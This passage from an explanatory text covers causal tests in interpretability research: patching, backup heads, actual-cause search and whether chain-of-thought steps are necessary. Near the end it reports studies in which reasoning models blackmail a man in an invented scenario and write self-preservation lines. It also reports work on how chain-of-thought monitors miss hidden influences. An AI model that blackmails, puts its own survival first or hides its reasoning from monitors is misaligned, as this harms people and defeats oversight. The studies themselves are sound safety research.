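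Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step, so they can compute what the model would have written in a particular run. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) deals with text whose random numbers nobody saved. It infers which random numbers could have produced the text, then uses them to generate what the model would have written after a change to its internals. Many sets of random numbers fit the same text, so this method gives a range of possible texts and, at best, a probability that the changed component was necessary.

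Holding the randomness fixed in this way makes necessity harder to establish because, according to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), it always increases the counterfactual probability of the token the model actually produced. In the example, "is" has a probability of 0.5 after the ablation, but 5/6 given that the sampler drew "is" the first time. This is reasonable for a single case, since the draw is part of what happened. But Chatzi and colleagues chose the stability property, and the model's weights do not require it. A claim that a component was necessary for a sampled word should therefore name the sampler. Often it is simpler to claim only that the component was necessary for the word's probability to be as high as 0.6.

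### What an exact answer leaves open

Even with no sampling, a rerun gives an exact result only for the chosen replacement value, and it gives no basis for choosing that value. It also doesn't establish what the component represents. "The managers" differs from "The manager" both in number and in ending with an "s", so a component that detected only a final "s" would pass the patching test as well as one that tracked number. Patching between "The child" and "The children" would help to tell them apart, since neither ends in "s". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists changing several correlated variables at once among the main risks of patching.

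Information can also be present in a network without being necessary for its output. Joshi and colleagues describe research on BERT, a Google language model, in which a simple classifier could identify a word's part of speech from the model's activations with over 97 per cent accuracy. Like the barometer's record, this accuracy was a correlation and did not show that the model needed the information. When other researchers removed the information that such classifiers use, the model predicted words almost as well as before, so the information was largely unnecessary for those predictions.

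A result for one prompt is a token claim, and it may not hold for others. A component that was necessary for "is" after "The manager" may do nothing after "The key to the cabinets", where a plural noun stands between the subject and the verb. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching supports no conclusions beyond the kinds of prompt tested. Joshi and colleagues report that some circuits found on one set of prompts have proved brittle on others. Testing more prompts and keeping some aside until the hypothesis is settled both help, but researchers still have to decide which prompts the claim covers.

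Necessity also doesn't imply uniqueness, since an answer can need many components. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a search for the circuit in a small network. Several candidates got perfect scores for both necessity and sufficiency. To separate them, the researchers also noised and denoised the rest of the network to test whether it could produce the answer without the candidate. One set of components then scored best, but several versions of it, with different connections between the same components, still had identical scores. A researcher who tested only one candidate could have called it the mechanism without knowing about the others.

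### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. This can happen even in the toy network with one input x, where h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 2), and the answer is "yes" if 2h₁ − h₂ is above zero. On the input 3, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 1. If we patch in h₁ = 0.4, its value on the input 0.4, and leave h₂ at 1, the output is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the answer is "no". Without the patch, the answer is "yes" for 3, 0.4 and every other positive number. The patch changes the answer only because it combines values of h₁ and h₂ that no input produces together.

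The answer would have been "no" if h₁ had been 0.4 and h₂ had stayed the same. But this doesn't show that a low h₁ normally causes the network to answer "no".

Grant, Han and colleagues show that such states are common in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). They first prove it for a simple case. Suppose the natural values of two activations fill a circle of radius r centred on (0, 0). The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and so outside the circle. They extend the proof to nearly every other shape, except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

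They then tested three common methods on real networks, and each moved the activations further from natural ones than ordinary variation would explain. Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching in activations from another prompt tends to cause less of this shift than ablation does. But a value that is natural on one prompt can still be unnatural in combination with the other activations on a different prompt.

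Some of these departures are harmless. Suppose the next layer uses only the sum of two activations. Adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other may produce a pair of values that never occurs naturally, but the next layer computes what it did before. The change doesn't affect a claim about the model's output, but it can undermine a claim about what each activation contributes to the sum, because both contributions have changed. Grant and colleagues therefore hold that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being tested.

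Grant and colleagues describe two ways that putting a network into an unnatural state can mislead researchers. In the first, the unnatural state activates a pathway that the network does not use on ordinary inputs, and that pathway happens to produce the predicted answer. A researcher who patches a component and sees "is" change to "are" would then wrongly conclude that the component normally controls the verb. In the second, the intervention also changes behaviour that the test doesn't measure. For example, the verb changes as predicted, but the network would now go wrong on some longer sentence that nobody tried. Grant and colleagues demonstrate both with artificial examples, so they show that these errors are possible but not how often they affect published results.

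As a partial remedy, they add a penalty for unnatural states when they train the method that selects what to patch. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the method's accuracy in predicting the model's behaviour. They present it as a first step. The penalty discourages even harmless departures from natural states, because researchers do not yet have a general way to tell which departures matter.

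## Backup components and the causes they hide

When a researcher ablates a component, another component sometimes compensates, and the output stays the same. The ablation then suggests that the first component had no part in producing the output, even if it had produced it alone before the ablation.

### A network that repairs itself

A network with one input x and two components is enough to show this:

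A = max(0, x)

B = max(0, x − A)

Y = A + B

Component A passes any positive input through, and B passes through whatever A leaves out. When the input x is 1, A is 1 and B is 0, so the output Y is 1.

| What we change | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 and freeze B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The *total effect* of A is the change in Y when we remove A and let B respond. It is 0, because B takes over. The *direct effect* is the change in Y when we remove A but hold B at its normal value, and it is 1. Since the total effect is 0, Y would still have been 1 without A, so A fails the but-for test and was not necessary for that result. The direct effect shows that all of Y came from A. The case of Suzy and Billy has the same structure, with Suzy's rock as A and Billy's as B.

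Setting B to 0 changes nothing either. A study that ablated one component at a time and recorded only total effects would find that neither component matters, although they are the network's only components.

A backup may also make up only part of the loss. Suppose B = max(0, 0.7 × (x − A)). Ablating A now lowers Y from 1 to 0.7, so the total effect is 0.3, while the direct effect is still 1. Researchers call this *self-repair*, and we can measure it as a share of the direct effect:

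share repaired = (direct effect − total effect) / direct effect

Here the share is 70 per cent. If the network answers "yes" whenever Y is above 0.5, A was necessary for Y to reach 1, but not for the "yes" answer.

A gap between the direct and total effects does not prove that there is a backup. Suppose that instead of B the network has a component C = −0.4 × A, which partly cancels A, and that Y = A + C. Normally Y is 0.6. Ablating A also brings C to 0, so Y falls to 0 and the total effect is 0.6. If we freeze C at −0.4, Y falls to −0.4 and the direct effect is 1. By the formula, the network has repaired 40 per cent of the loss, but nothing has taken A's place. The total effect is smaller than the direct effect because ablating A also removes C's negative contribution.

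### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the best-known backup components in GPT-2 small. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), introduced the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the model gave the right name on only 79.7 per cent of prompts. A claim that some head was necessary for the right name can only be about those prompts.

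The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose works in three steps:

1. Duplicate Token Heads pick out the name that has already appeared, in this case "John".
2. S-Inhibition Heads keep later heads from attending to that name.
3. Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The circuit also contains Backup Name Mover Heads, which do not normally copy the name but start to when a researcher knocks out the regular Name Mover Heads. The regular heads are therefore like A, and the backup heads are like B.

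Another group, the Negative Name Mover Heads, lowers the model's confidence in the name that the regular heads promote. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the model's loss when it is wrong. If these heads respond to what the Name Mover Heads write, they behave like C, and ablating the Name Mover Heads would weaken them too. A small total effect could then come from backup heads taking over, negative heads weakening, or both. Freezing one group at a time would show how much each contributes.

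Mueller counts both backup heads and the Hydra effect as cases of preemption. In the Hydra effect, which McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023, one layer of a language model compensates when a researcher ablates another. Both examples predate Mueller's paper, so he could treat preemption in language models as established.

### Redundant causes that ablation misses

Preemption and overdetermination are two kinds of redundancy that Mueller thinks current methods handle badly. He expects redundancy to be common because a layer contains many neurons that act at the same time, and because researchers can often remove parts of a trained network with little loss in performance.

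In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron responds to geographical terms, another responds to political terms, and both feed a third that promotes the names of countries. Suppose a question contains both kinds of term, each of the first two neurons sends a signal of 3, and the third cannot go above 3.2. Ablating either of the first two lowers the third from 3.2 to 3, while ablating both lowers it to 0. A study that ablates one component at a time and keeps only those with an effect of at least 0.5 would discard both. Their effects would be visible on questions that contain only one kind of term, so Mueller recommends testing on varied data.

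Mueller expects backups to be easier to find than overdetermining causes, because a researcher can ablate the components already found and see whether new ones begin to matter. In the A–B network, once A is set to 0, ablating B lowers Y from 1 to 0. But the researcher has to find A first. Mueller writes that a simple ablation would reveal the main component and miss only the backup, which is true if the backup is partial. A complete backup hides the main component as well.

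Mueller argues that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, researchers would miss the same kinds in every study, and their picture of the model would be biased as well as incomplete. That would be a problem even for a researcher willing to miss a few components because there are so many to search.

### Dependence that does not carry along a chain

The second problem Mueller raises is that dependence is not always transitive, as the hiker and the boulder illustrate. The A–B network is another example. When the input is 1, B depends on A, since setting A to 0 raises B from 0 to 1. Y depends on B, since raising B from 0 to 1 while A stays at 1 raises Y to 2. Yet Y does not depend on A.

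Mueller expects most chains in neural networks to be like this, because a neuron usually affects later neurons by many routes, whose effects can offset each other. A chain is safer when every route has to pass through a single point. The full set of activations at the end of a layer is such a point, but it mixes too much information to be easy to interpret.

If a circuit diagram has an arrow from one component to a second and another from the second to the output, it does not follow that the output depends on the first. Some methods avoid this mistaken inference by keeping only components whose ablation changes the output, but they then leave out components that explain how the others became active.

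Mueller illustrates the problem with Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list, predicting "4" after items numbered 1, 2 and 3. In 2024, Marks and colleagues had found a circuit for this behavior, made up of features from sparse autoencoders. They concluded that the model combines two mechanisms, one that promotes the next item in any ordered list and one that copies elements from earlier in the text. But the feature behind the first mechanism, in layer 3 (counting from 0), had no incoming connections in their circuit, so the circuit didn't explain what made the feature active.

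Mueller reran the same method with one change. Instead of asking what raised the score of "4", he asked what raised the activation of that feature. A chain of earlier features appeared:

- In layer 0, features detect particular numbers.
- In layer 1, features detect sequences of numbers in any order.
- In layer 2, features detect increasing sequences.

A parallel chain starts from commas and builds up to comma-separated lists of numbers. These chains suggest that the layer-3 feature responds mainly to numbers, not to ordered lists in general.

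The two searches test for different effects, so both circuits can be right. A feature that detects increasing sequences may have been necessary for the layer-3 feature's activation but not for "4", because the model had another mechanism for producing it. Mueller calls the case an anecdote and reports that the new search also found features that respond to numbered citations, which may only reflect the texts in the sample. Including every local dependence would soon make a circuit unreadable, so he would keep some of them, treat each arrow as a claim about only the two components it joins, and check the result on a separate set of texts that differ in controlled ways.

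### Looking for what single ablations miss

To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends ablating components and also raising their values. On the input −1, A, B and Y in the small network are all 0. Setting either A or B to 1 raises Y to 1, so the test finds both. But the test shows only that a component could produce an answer, and the component may have played no part in the answer the network actually gave.

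The other approach is to ablate components in sets. Testing every set is infeasible for a large model, so Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set by adding whichever component makes the most difference at each step. This can fail when components are completely redundant, because if no single ablation changes anything, there is no basis for choosing the first component. He also suggests building toy models with known backups and redundant causes, so that researchers can check whether a method finds them.

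In 2024 Mueller added that researchers had found preemption in language models, but nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. He thought that when several components promote the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference that ordinary ablation can detect.

Chen and colleagues came closest to such a demonstration. They sorted connections in GPT-2 small into ANDs, ORs and adders by whether noising, denoising or both could find them. On the task with John and Mary, they compared the result with the functions Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. Connections that formed an OR came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while those that formed an AND typically came from components with different functions. We would expect this if the connections in an OR are interchangeable.

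Because the test cuts individual connections rather than whole components, a backup like B cannot make A's connection look like one of two inputs to an OR. If we cut only the connection from A to Y, B still receives A's normal value and stays at 0, so Y falls to 0. When cutting a connection has no effect, the more likely explanation is that other connections are already carrying the same signal, which is simultaneous overdetermination. But a backup further along could produce the same result by responding when the receiving component becomes inactive.

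The amount of overdetermination found depends on the search method. A greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and adder connections, whereas a method that scores each connection by its own effect found far more adders. The adders also contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds, which fits Mueller's expectation. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, so this evidence doesn't refute his caveat about large models.

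Redundancy also makes the circuits a search finds vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times from different random starting points and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the John and Mary task, one method averaged about 510 more differences per pair with noising alone than with both noising and denoising, and another averaged 127 more. Whether a connection appears in a published circuit can therefore depend partly on chance.

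### Whether an idle backup is a cause

On the input 1, B is 0 and adds nothing to Y. Was it a cause of the output?

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses Halpern's modified definition to answer the same question about the two children and the bottle. No single event was a but-for cause of the shattering, but four pairs of events were. Each pair combines one event on Suzy's side (her throw or her rock's hit) with one on Billy's (his throw or his rock's miss). Billy's throw appears in two of these pairs, but only Suzy's throw and her rock's hit count as actual causes by themselves.

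By the same definition, A is an actual cause of Y being above 0, since Y falls to 0 if we ablate A and freeze B. B is not a cause of this, because no value it can take brings Y down to 0 while A is 1. But B being 0 was necessary for Y to be exactly 1, since Y would have been 2 if B had been 1.

Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) point out in *What caused what?* that we can record every parameter and state of AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, and still not know what caused it to choose a particular move. To identify causes, they average over all possible states of the other elements, weighting each equally, whereas most definitions of a cause look for one suitable contingency.

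Suppose A and B can each be only on or off, and the output is on if either is. If all four combinations are weighted equally, the output has a 3/4 chance of being on. That chance rises to 1 when A is on and falls to 1/2 when B is off. This agrees with the verdict that the idle backup, B, did not help to cause the output. The weakness of the method is that it gives equal weight to combinations that may never occur, such as A and B both on in the small network.

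B stays inactive on every input to the intact network. If x is positive, A passes all of it on, and if x is zero or negative, there is nothing to pass on. We can therefore leave B out when explaining how the network turns inputs into outputs, but not when predicting what an ablation will do. The finding that Y would have been 1 without A is correct, but it describes a state that only an intervention can produce. Real backup heads may be different, since they could take over on inputs where the regular heads do badly. Knocking out the regular heads doesn't show whether this happens, so we would have to look at ordinary runs.

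Backups also matter when someone wants to remove an ability from a model. Deleting A would leave the A–B network's behaviour unchanged on every input, so for this purpose B is part of the mechanism, even though it did not cause any particular output.

### What an exhaustive search involves

To find A's contribution, we had to ablate A and freeze B. In a larger network, we do not know in advance which components to ablate and which to freeze. If we fix a replacement value for each component, we can do one of three things with each component. We can ablate it, freeze it at its normal value, or let it respond. With n components, there are 3ⁿ combinations.

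*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) searches through such combinations of input features instead of internal components. In its example, a bank uses a network to score loan applicants and treats anyone who scores 0.5 or more as high risk. Each applicant has five yes-or-no features: high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. The features affect one another. For example, an applicant with negative cashflow and no guarantor usually has unsecured exposure.

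One applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network's score is 0.66.

| What we change | Negative cashflow | Unsecured exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | No | High risk |
| Remove the high expenses | Yes | No | Low risk |
| Remove the negative cashflow | No | Yes | High risk |
| Remove the negative cashflow and freeze exposure | No | No | Low risk |

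High expenses were a but-for cause of the result, but negative cashflow was not. Removing negative cashflow gives the applicant unsecured exposure, which keeps the score high. Negative cashflow counts as an actual cause only if we hold exposure at its actual value. So exposure is a backup among the inputs, as B was among the components.

Better cashflow oddly creates unsecured exposure for this applicant because of how the model's equations treat exceptions. Applicants with negative cashflow and no guarantor usually have unsecured exposure, but this one has none. The equations keep the applicant an exception when the facts change, so when cashflow improves and the usual rule predicts no exposure, the applicant has some. Examining the bank's network cannot show whether this is realistic, because that question is about the model of the applicant.

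### Ruling out many combinations at once

Strobel and colleagues avoid checking every combination separately by using a method called branch and bound. For each candidate cause, it works as follows:

1. Change the candidate and leave open which of the other features to freeze.
2. Calculate a range that is sure to contain every score the network could give under any of those choices.
3. If the whole range is 0.5 or above, no choice makes the applicant low risk, so discard them all.
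4. If the whole range is below 0.5, every choice does, so the candidate passes.
5. Otherwise, pick one undecided feature, consider freezing it and not freezing it separately, and repeat.

When the candidate is high income, the first range runs from 0.08 to 1.00, which is too wide to show whether income was a cause. After the algorithm splits on cashflow and then on expenses, all four ranges lie at or above 0.5, so income alone was not a cause. When the candidate is negative cashflow, one split on exposure is enough. If exposure responds, the applicant is still high risk, and if it is frozen, the applicant is low risk.

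The algorithm tests single features first, then pairs, and so on, skipping any set that contains a cause it has already found. Strobel and colleagues prove that it finds every actual cause and the smallest set of features that must be frozen to reveal each one. In tests on randomly generated models with a limit of three minutes per run, it finished every run with up to 28 features. At 30 features a third of the runs timed out, and at 34 all of them did. Checking every combination directly failed at 22 features or more.

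Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7 per cent had more than one minimal cause, 13.0 per cent had exactly one, and the rest had none. A method that stops at the first cause would therefore often give an incomplete explanation. Only 52 of the 10,885 causes (0.5 per cent) were single features, so a search that changed one feature at a time would have missed nearly all of them. However, these models were random, and a few runs with very many causes can dominate the total.

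### What "spurious" means here

Strobel and colleagues also tested a network trained on records from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps people in the United States buy food. The network flags households whose benefits may need checking. Ten of its 20 features follow logically from the other ten. For example, if a household has an elderly member, then it has an elderly or disabled member.

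Across the 11 distinct profiles of flagged households, the median number of causes was 23. When the search ignored the links between features, the median rose to 50. That search reported 1,118 causes in total. Strobel and colleagues call 14.9 per cent of them spurious, because the household would still be flagged once the dependent features had changed as they should. In the random models the figure was 5.0 per cent. The 14.9 per cent figure depends on one network and a simplified version of the program's rules, so Strobel and colleagues do not offer it as a general estimate.

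Each "spurious" change still passes the main condition for an actual cause under Halpern's modified definition, although the set of changed features may not be minimal. The search that ignored the links changed some features and kept all the others at their actual values, which the definition allows as a contingency. These changes do fail the but-for test, in which the dependent features respond. Negative cashflow failed that test too, yet Strobel and colleagues rightly list it as an actual cause of the loan decision. A household that wants to know what would have kept it from being flagged needs the but-for answer, so for that purpose the 14.9 per cent are mistakes.

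### How far this is from a language model

Woydt and colleagues also list every actual cause, but their algorithm searches in the opposite direction, starting from the absence of the outcome and working back through the equations to find which combinations of values could have produced that absence. It can then check a candidate cause by looking it up instead of trying alternative values one by one. This helps when variables have many values, whereas Strobel and colleagues' algorithm handles only yes-or-no features.

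The algorithm uses a lot of memory because it stores whole combinations of values, and each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. On a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, it completed all 390 test models, which had up to 15 variables, but it ran out of memory at 16. Methods that look for a single cause were faster, as Woydt and colleagues expected, because that task is easier.

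In the worst case both algorithms still face a number of combinations that grows as 3ⁿ.

| What the variables are | Number of variables | Combinations (3ⁿ) |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the loan example | 5 | 243 |
| Variables in Woydt and colleagues' largest models | 15 | 14 million |
| Features in Strobel and colleagues' largest fully solved set | 28 | 23 trillion |
| Attention heads in GPT-2 small | 144 | About 5 × 10⁶⁸ |

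The last row covers only the attention heads of a small 2019 model. The circuits that Chen and colleagues studied in the same model had 100 to 5,000 connections, and even 100 connections allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. Pruning helps a lot, but the two algorithms already relied on it to reach 15 and 28 variables.

The size of the network is less of an obstacle. With ten features, the running time hardly changed when Strobel and colleagues increased the number of hidden units from 96 to 8,160. The search slows down as the number of things we might change or freeze grows, so a researcher can make it manageable by choosing fewer of them.

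One way to look for heads that cover for each other is to ablate only small sets of them. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and ablating each pair on one prompt is feasible. This would reveal any two heads that cover for each other, but not a group of three in which any one is enough. Another way is to treat a whole family of heads as a single variable. Six of the families in Wang and colleagues' circuit give only 729 combinations. But this works only if someone has already sorted the heads correctly, and it cannot detect redundancy within a family, where Chen and colleagues found most of the ORs.

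## Whether a written reasoning step was necessary for a model's answer

Many language models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether a model would have given the same answer without a particular step, a researcher must delete that step and also decide what happens to the sentences after it, since each sentence depends on the ones before it. This decision complicates a test that looks easier than testing a claim about a component, because anyone can read the text and delete a sentence.

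Because models usually choose their words partly at random, researchers generate many continuations and compare how often each answer comes up.

### Ways to take away a step

Suppose a school buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and 5 loose pens, at £2 a pen. Asked what the school pays, a model writes three steps and answers £58:

1. Four boxes of 6 hold 24 pens.
2. With the 5 loose pens, that makes 29.
3. At £2 each, 29 pens cost £58.

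The table shows how tests of the first step might turn out.

| Test | What the model writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete step 1 and keep steps 2 and 3 | Only the answer | £58 |
| Delete step 1 and let the model continue | "4 × 6 = 24", then much as before | £58 |
| Replace step 1 with "Each box costs £12" and let the model continue | Four boxes cost £48 and the loose pens £10 | £58 |
| Replace step 1 with "Four boxes of 6 hold 26 pens" and let the model continue | 31 pens cost £62 | £62 |
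| Forbid written reasoning | Only the answer | £54 |

The first test reveals little, because step 2 already contains the result of step 1. Step 1 affected the answer through the text that the test freezes, so freezing that text hides the fact that step 1 was a cause. In Suzy's case, freezing part of the situation revealed that her throw was a cause.

Letting the model continue is a but-for test, because everything that depended on the step can change. Here the model writes the step again, so the restated sentence acts as a backup. The test shows that the model did not need the sentence in that place, but it does not show that the model could do without the calculation. The third test does show this, because there is another way to reach £58.

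Replacing the step with a wrong one changes the answer, which shows that the model uses the step's content. This change does not show that the model needed the step, because the test replaces the step instead of removing it. The last test shows that the model had to write something to get £58, but it does not show which step mattered.

### Deletion against resampling

Some recent work still keeps the later text when testing a step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deletes one sentence at a time, gives the model the rest, and defines necessity as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. In the pens example, that share could be zero even though the model used every step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from changing single steps in this way. It attributes them to redundancy, since the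 model could recover the answer from other steps.

An older method, which Lanham and colleagues used in 2023, stops the model partway through its reasoning and forces it to answer. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling, in which the model continues from the chosen point and writes new steps before it answers. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. For each sentence in a solution, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it. Of those without it, they counted only the ones in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning.

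One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first assumed that each of the five base-16 digits needs four binary digits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. Sentence 13 was a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forced answering did not show this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

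The two tests also ranked kinds of sentence differently. Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effect under resampling. This is probably because once the model has chosen a plan, it will carry out the calculations in almost any continuation.

Resampling can still miss the importance of a step that the model restates later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until a sentence's content no longer appeared anywhere in the text. They studied four reasoning models in an invented scenario where a model may blackmail a man over an affair, using 20 texts from each model and 100 continuations per sentence. With ordinary resampling, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. After they removed the restatements, sentences that planned the blackmail seemed more important than the others.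 Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect.

Macar and colleagues suggest that these sentences are rationalisations rather than causes of the blackmail. The experiment supports this claim about the sentences, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, because deleting a statement of a motive doesn't necessarily remove whatever in the network produced the statement.

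The effect of replacing a sentence also depends on where the replacement comes from. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other texts, the effects were mostly near zero. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail. The handwritten and borrowed sentences often fitted badly, and the model ignored or soon overrode them. A small effect from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

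### The probability that a step was necessary

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's *advantage*, which is the probability of reaching the original answer after the step minus the probability just before it. They used 180 maths problems and sampled 10 solutions per problem from each main model, then 50 continuations from each step. In the smallest model, with extended reasoning mode off, only 1.8 per cent of steps clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

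In one solution, two steps began by suggesting that the model might have made an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. The bounds on the probability of necessity give a 45 to 51 per cent chance that the model needed that step to reach its answer. The comparison is with fresh continuations from just before the step, some of which may contain the same step.

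Other language models, given only the text, were poor at identifying which steps mattered. Even after training for the task, they did much worse on correct solutions than on incorrect ones.

Researchers have also applied Pearl's probabilities of causation to language models directly. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) used them to assess reasoning in general, and Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, defined them for single steps. Yu and colleagues replace a step, generate new later steps that avoid its content, and see how often the result is still correct. If the original text always leads to the correct answer, then

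probability of necessity and sufficiency = 1 − (share of correct answers after the change)

This is exact because the lower and upper bounds coincide when the outcome is certain to occur if the cause is present. But in practice, Yu and colleagues use a second model to score each altered solution for coherence and logic as well as for its answer. A step may therefore score highly because the solution reads badly without it.

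They then removed steps with low scores. With a 72-billion-parameter model and one way of generating replacements, solutions to the school-level problems in GSM8K shrank from 8.1 steps to 2.3 on average, while accuracy rose from 90.0 to 95.8 per cent. On AIME competition problems, the average fell only from 12.5 to 12.3. The procedure checks each original solution against the correct answer, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show how well the model would do unaided. The difference between the two sets still suggests that solutions to easy problems contain more dispensable steps.

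### Answering without writing anything

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning in three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 800 questions from each of four tests.

| Test | Average gain from written reasoning (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 60.6 |
| MATH, competition maths | 60.5 |
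| MMLU, general and specialist knowledge | 3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 1.4 |

On a fifth test, which covered programming, written reasoning lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 28.7 points. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) found similarly mixed results across 25 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B solved 85 per cent of GSM8K problems with written reasoning and 9 per cent without it, but did worse with written reasoning on tasks such as recommending films.

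Written reasoning can be necessary for some answers even when the average gain is near zero. On ARC-Challenge, the smallest model got 90.5 per cent right both with and without written reasoning. But it got 39 questions right only with the reasoning and another 39 only without it. Kurtulush always took the model's most likely next word, so random sampling did not cause these differences. Written reasoning was therefore necessary, compared with a direct answer, for about 5 per cent of the correct answers the model gave with it.

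Models also differ in what they can do without written reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 98.5 per cent of four-digit multiplications right without written reasoning. With the numbers 1 to 100 as filler before the answer, it got every multiplication right.

Forbidding written reasoning removes both its content and the extra computation that writing more tokens allows. An early study found that models gained nothing from filler (tokens that contain no reasoning), but *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes later work in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent on questions with three linked steps. To show that the content of the reasoning was necessary, a researcher should compare the model's answers after written reasoning with its answers after filler of the same length, as well as with its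 direct answers.

### If the answer stays the same

The best evidence that some steps do nothing comes from cutting the text short. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three reasoning models to answer after each sentence, on four sets of maths, logic and science problems. They kept only cases where writing had clearly helped. Typically a single sentence took the model from no firm answer to its final one, often around the middle of the text. They call the steps after that point epiphenomenal, meaning they have no influence on the answer.

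Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that whether the written reasoning was necessary depends on the difficulty of the question. On fairly easy MMLU questions, they could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from the models' activations long before the answers were apparent from the text. On hard science questions, predictions from DeepSeek-R1's activations and from its text improved at almost the same rate as it reasoned. The pattern was weaker for GPT-OSS. They got similar results by forcing the models to answer partway through their reasoning, a method that doesn't depend on reading activations.

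"Epiphenomenal" is still too strong a word for the text after the turning point. Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in one model's solutions to AIME problems. When they altered 20 per cent of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs if the changes came before the turning point and in 95 per cent if they came after. When they altered half the numbers, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. Changes to the later text therefore altered the answer in 28 per cent of runs, so that text can affect the answer. The comparison is also uneven, because they kept the earlier text intact when they altered the later text, but removed the later text when they altered the earlier text.

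A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but it could have corrected a wrong answer. A step can therefore be unnecessary in one solution and still help explain why the model is usually right. Du and colleagues found that in correct solutions from a model with its reasoning mode off, self-checks and expressions of doubt were the steps most likely to matter.

Some steps are logically required but have no measured effect. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression. If the model will evaluate a certain part of the expression in every continuation, writing that part down doesn't change the probability of the answer.

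For the same reason, their finding about where better performance comes from should be interpreted carefully. With the reasoning mode on, the share of solutions that were already likely at the first step to end correctly rose from 24 to 61 per cent. Du and colleagues say that these problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the continuations they measured still contained written reasoning, so the result shows that the model would probably reach the answer, not that it already had it.

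### If the answer changes

If a model cannot answer without writing, the text can't merely be a justification for an answer it already had. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each token, and it can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through the tokens the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. People can read that text by default, which gives some reason to expect it to show how the model reached its answer. The paper warns, however, that other relevant reasoning may not appear there.

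In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues tested whether written reasoning that is necessary for an answer reveals what influenced that answer. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model medical records and asked it to diagnose thyroid disease. They counted written reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. For each case, they generated many responses with and without one fact from the record.

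The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The written reasoning almost never openly used either fact. These minimums come from the same formula as the lower bound on the probability of necessity. Bürger and colleagues note that the percentages cannot be used to identify which individual responses a fact influenced.

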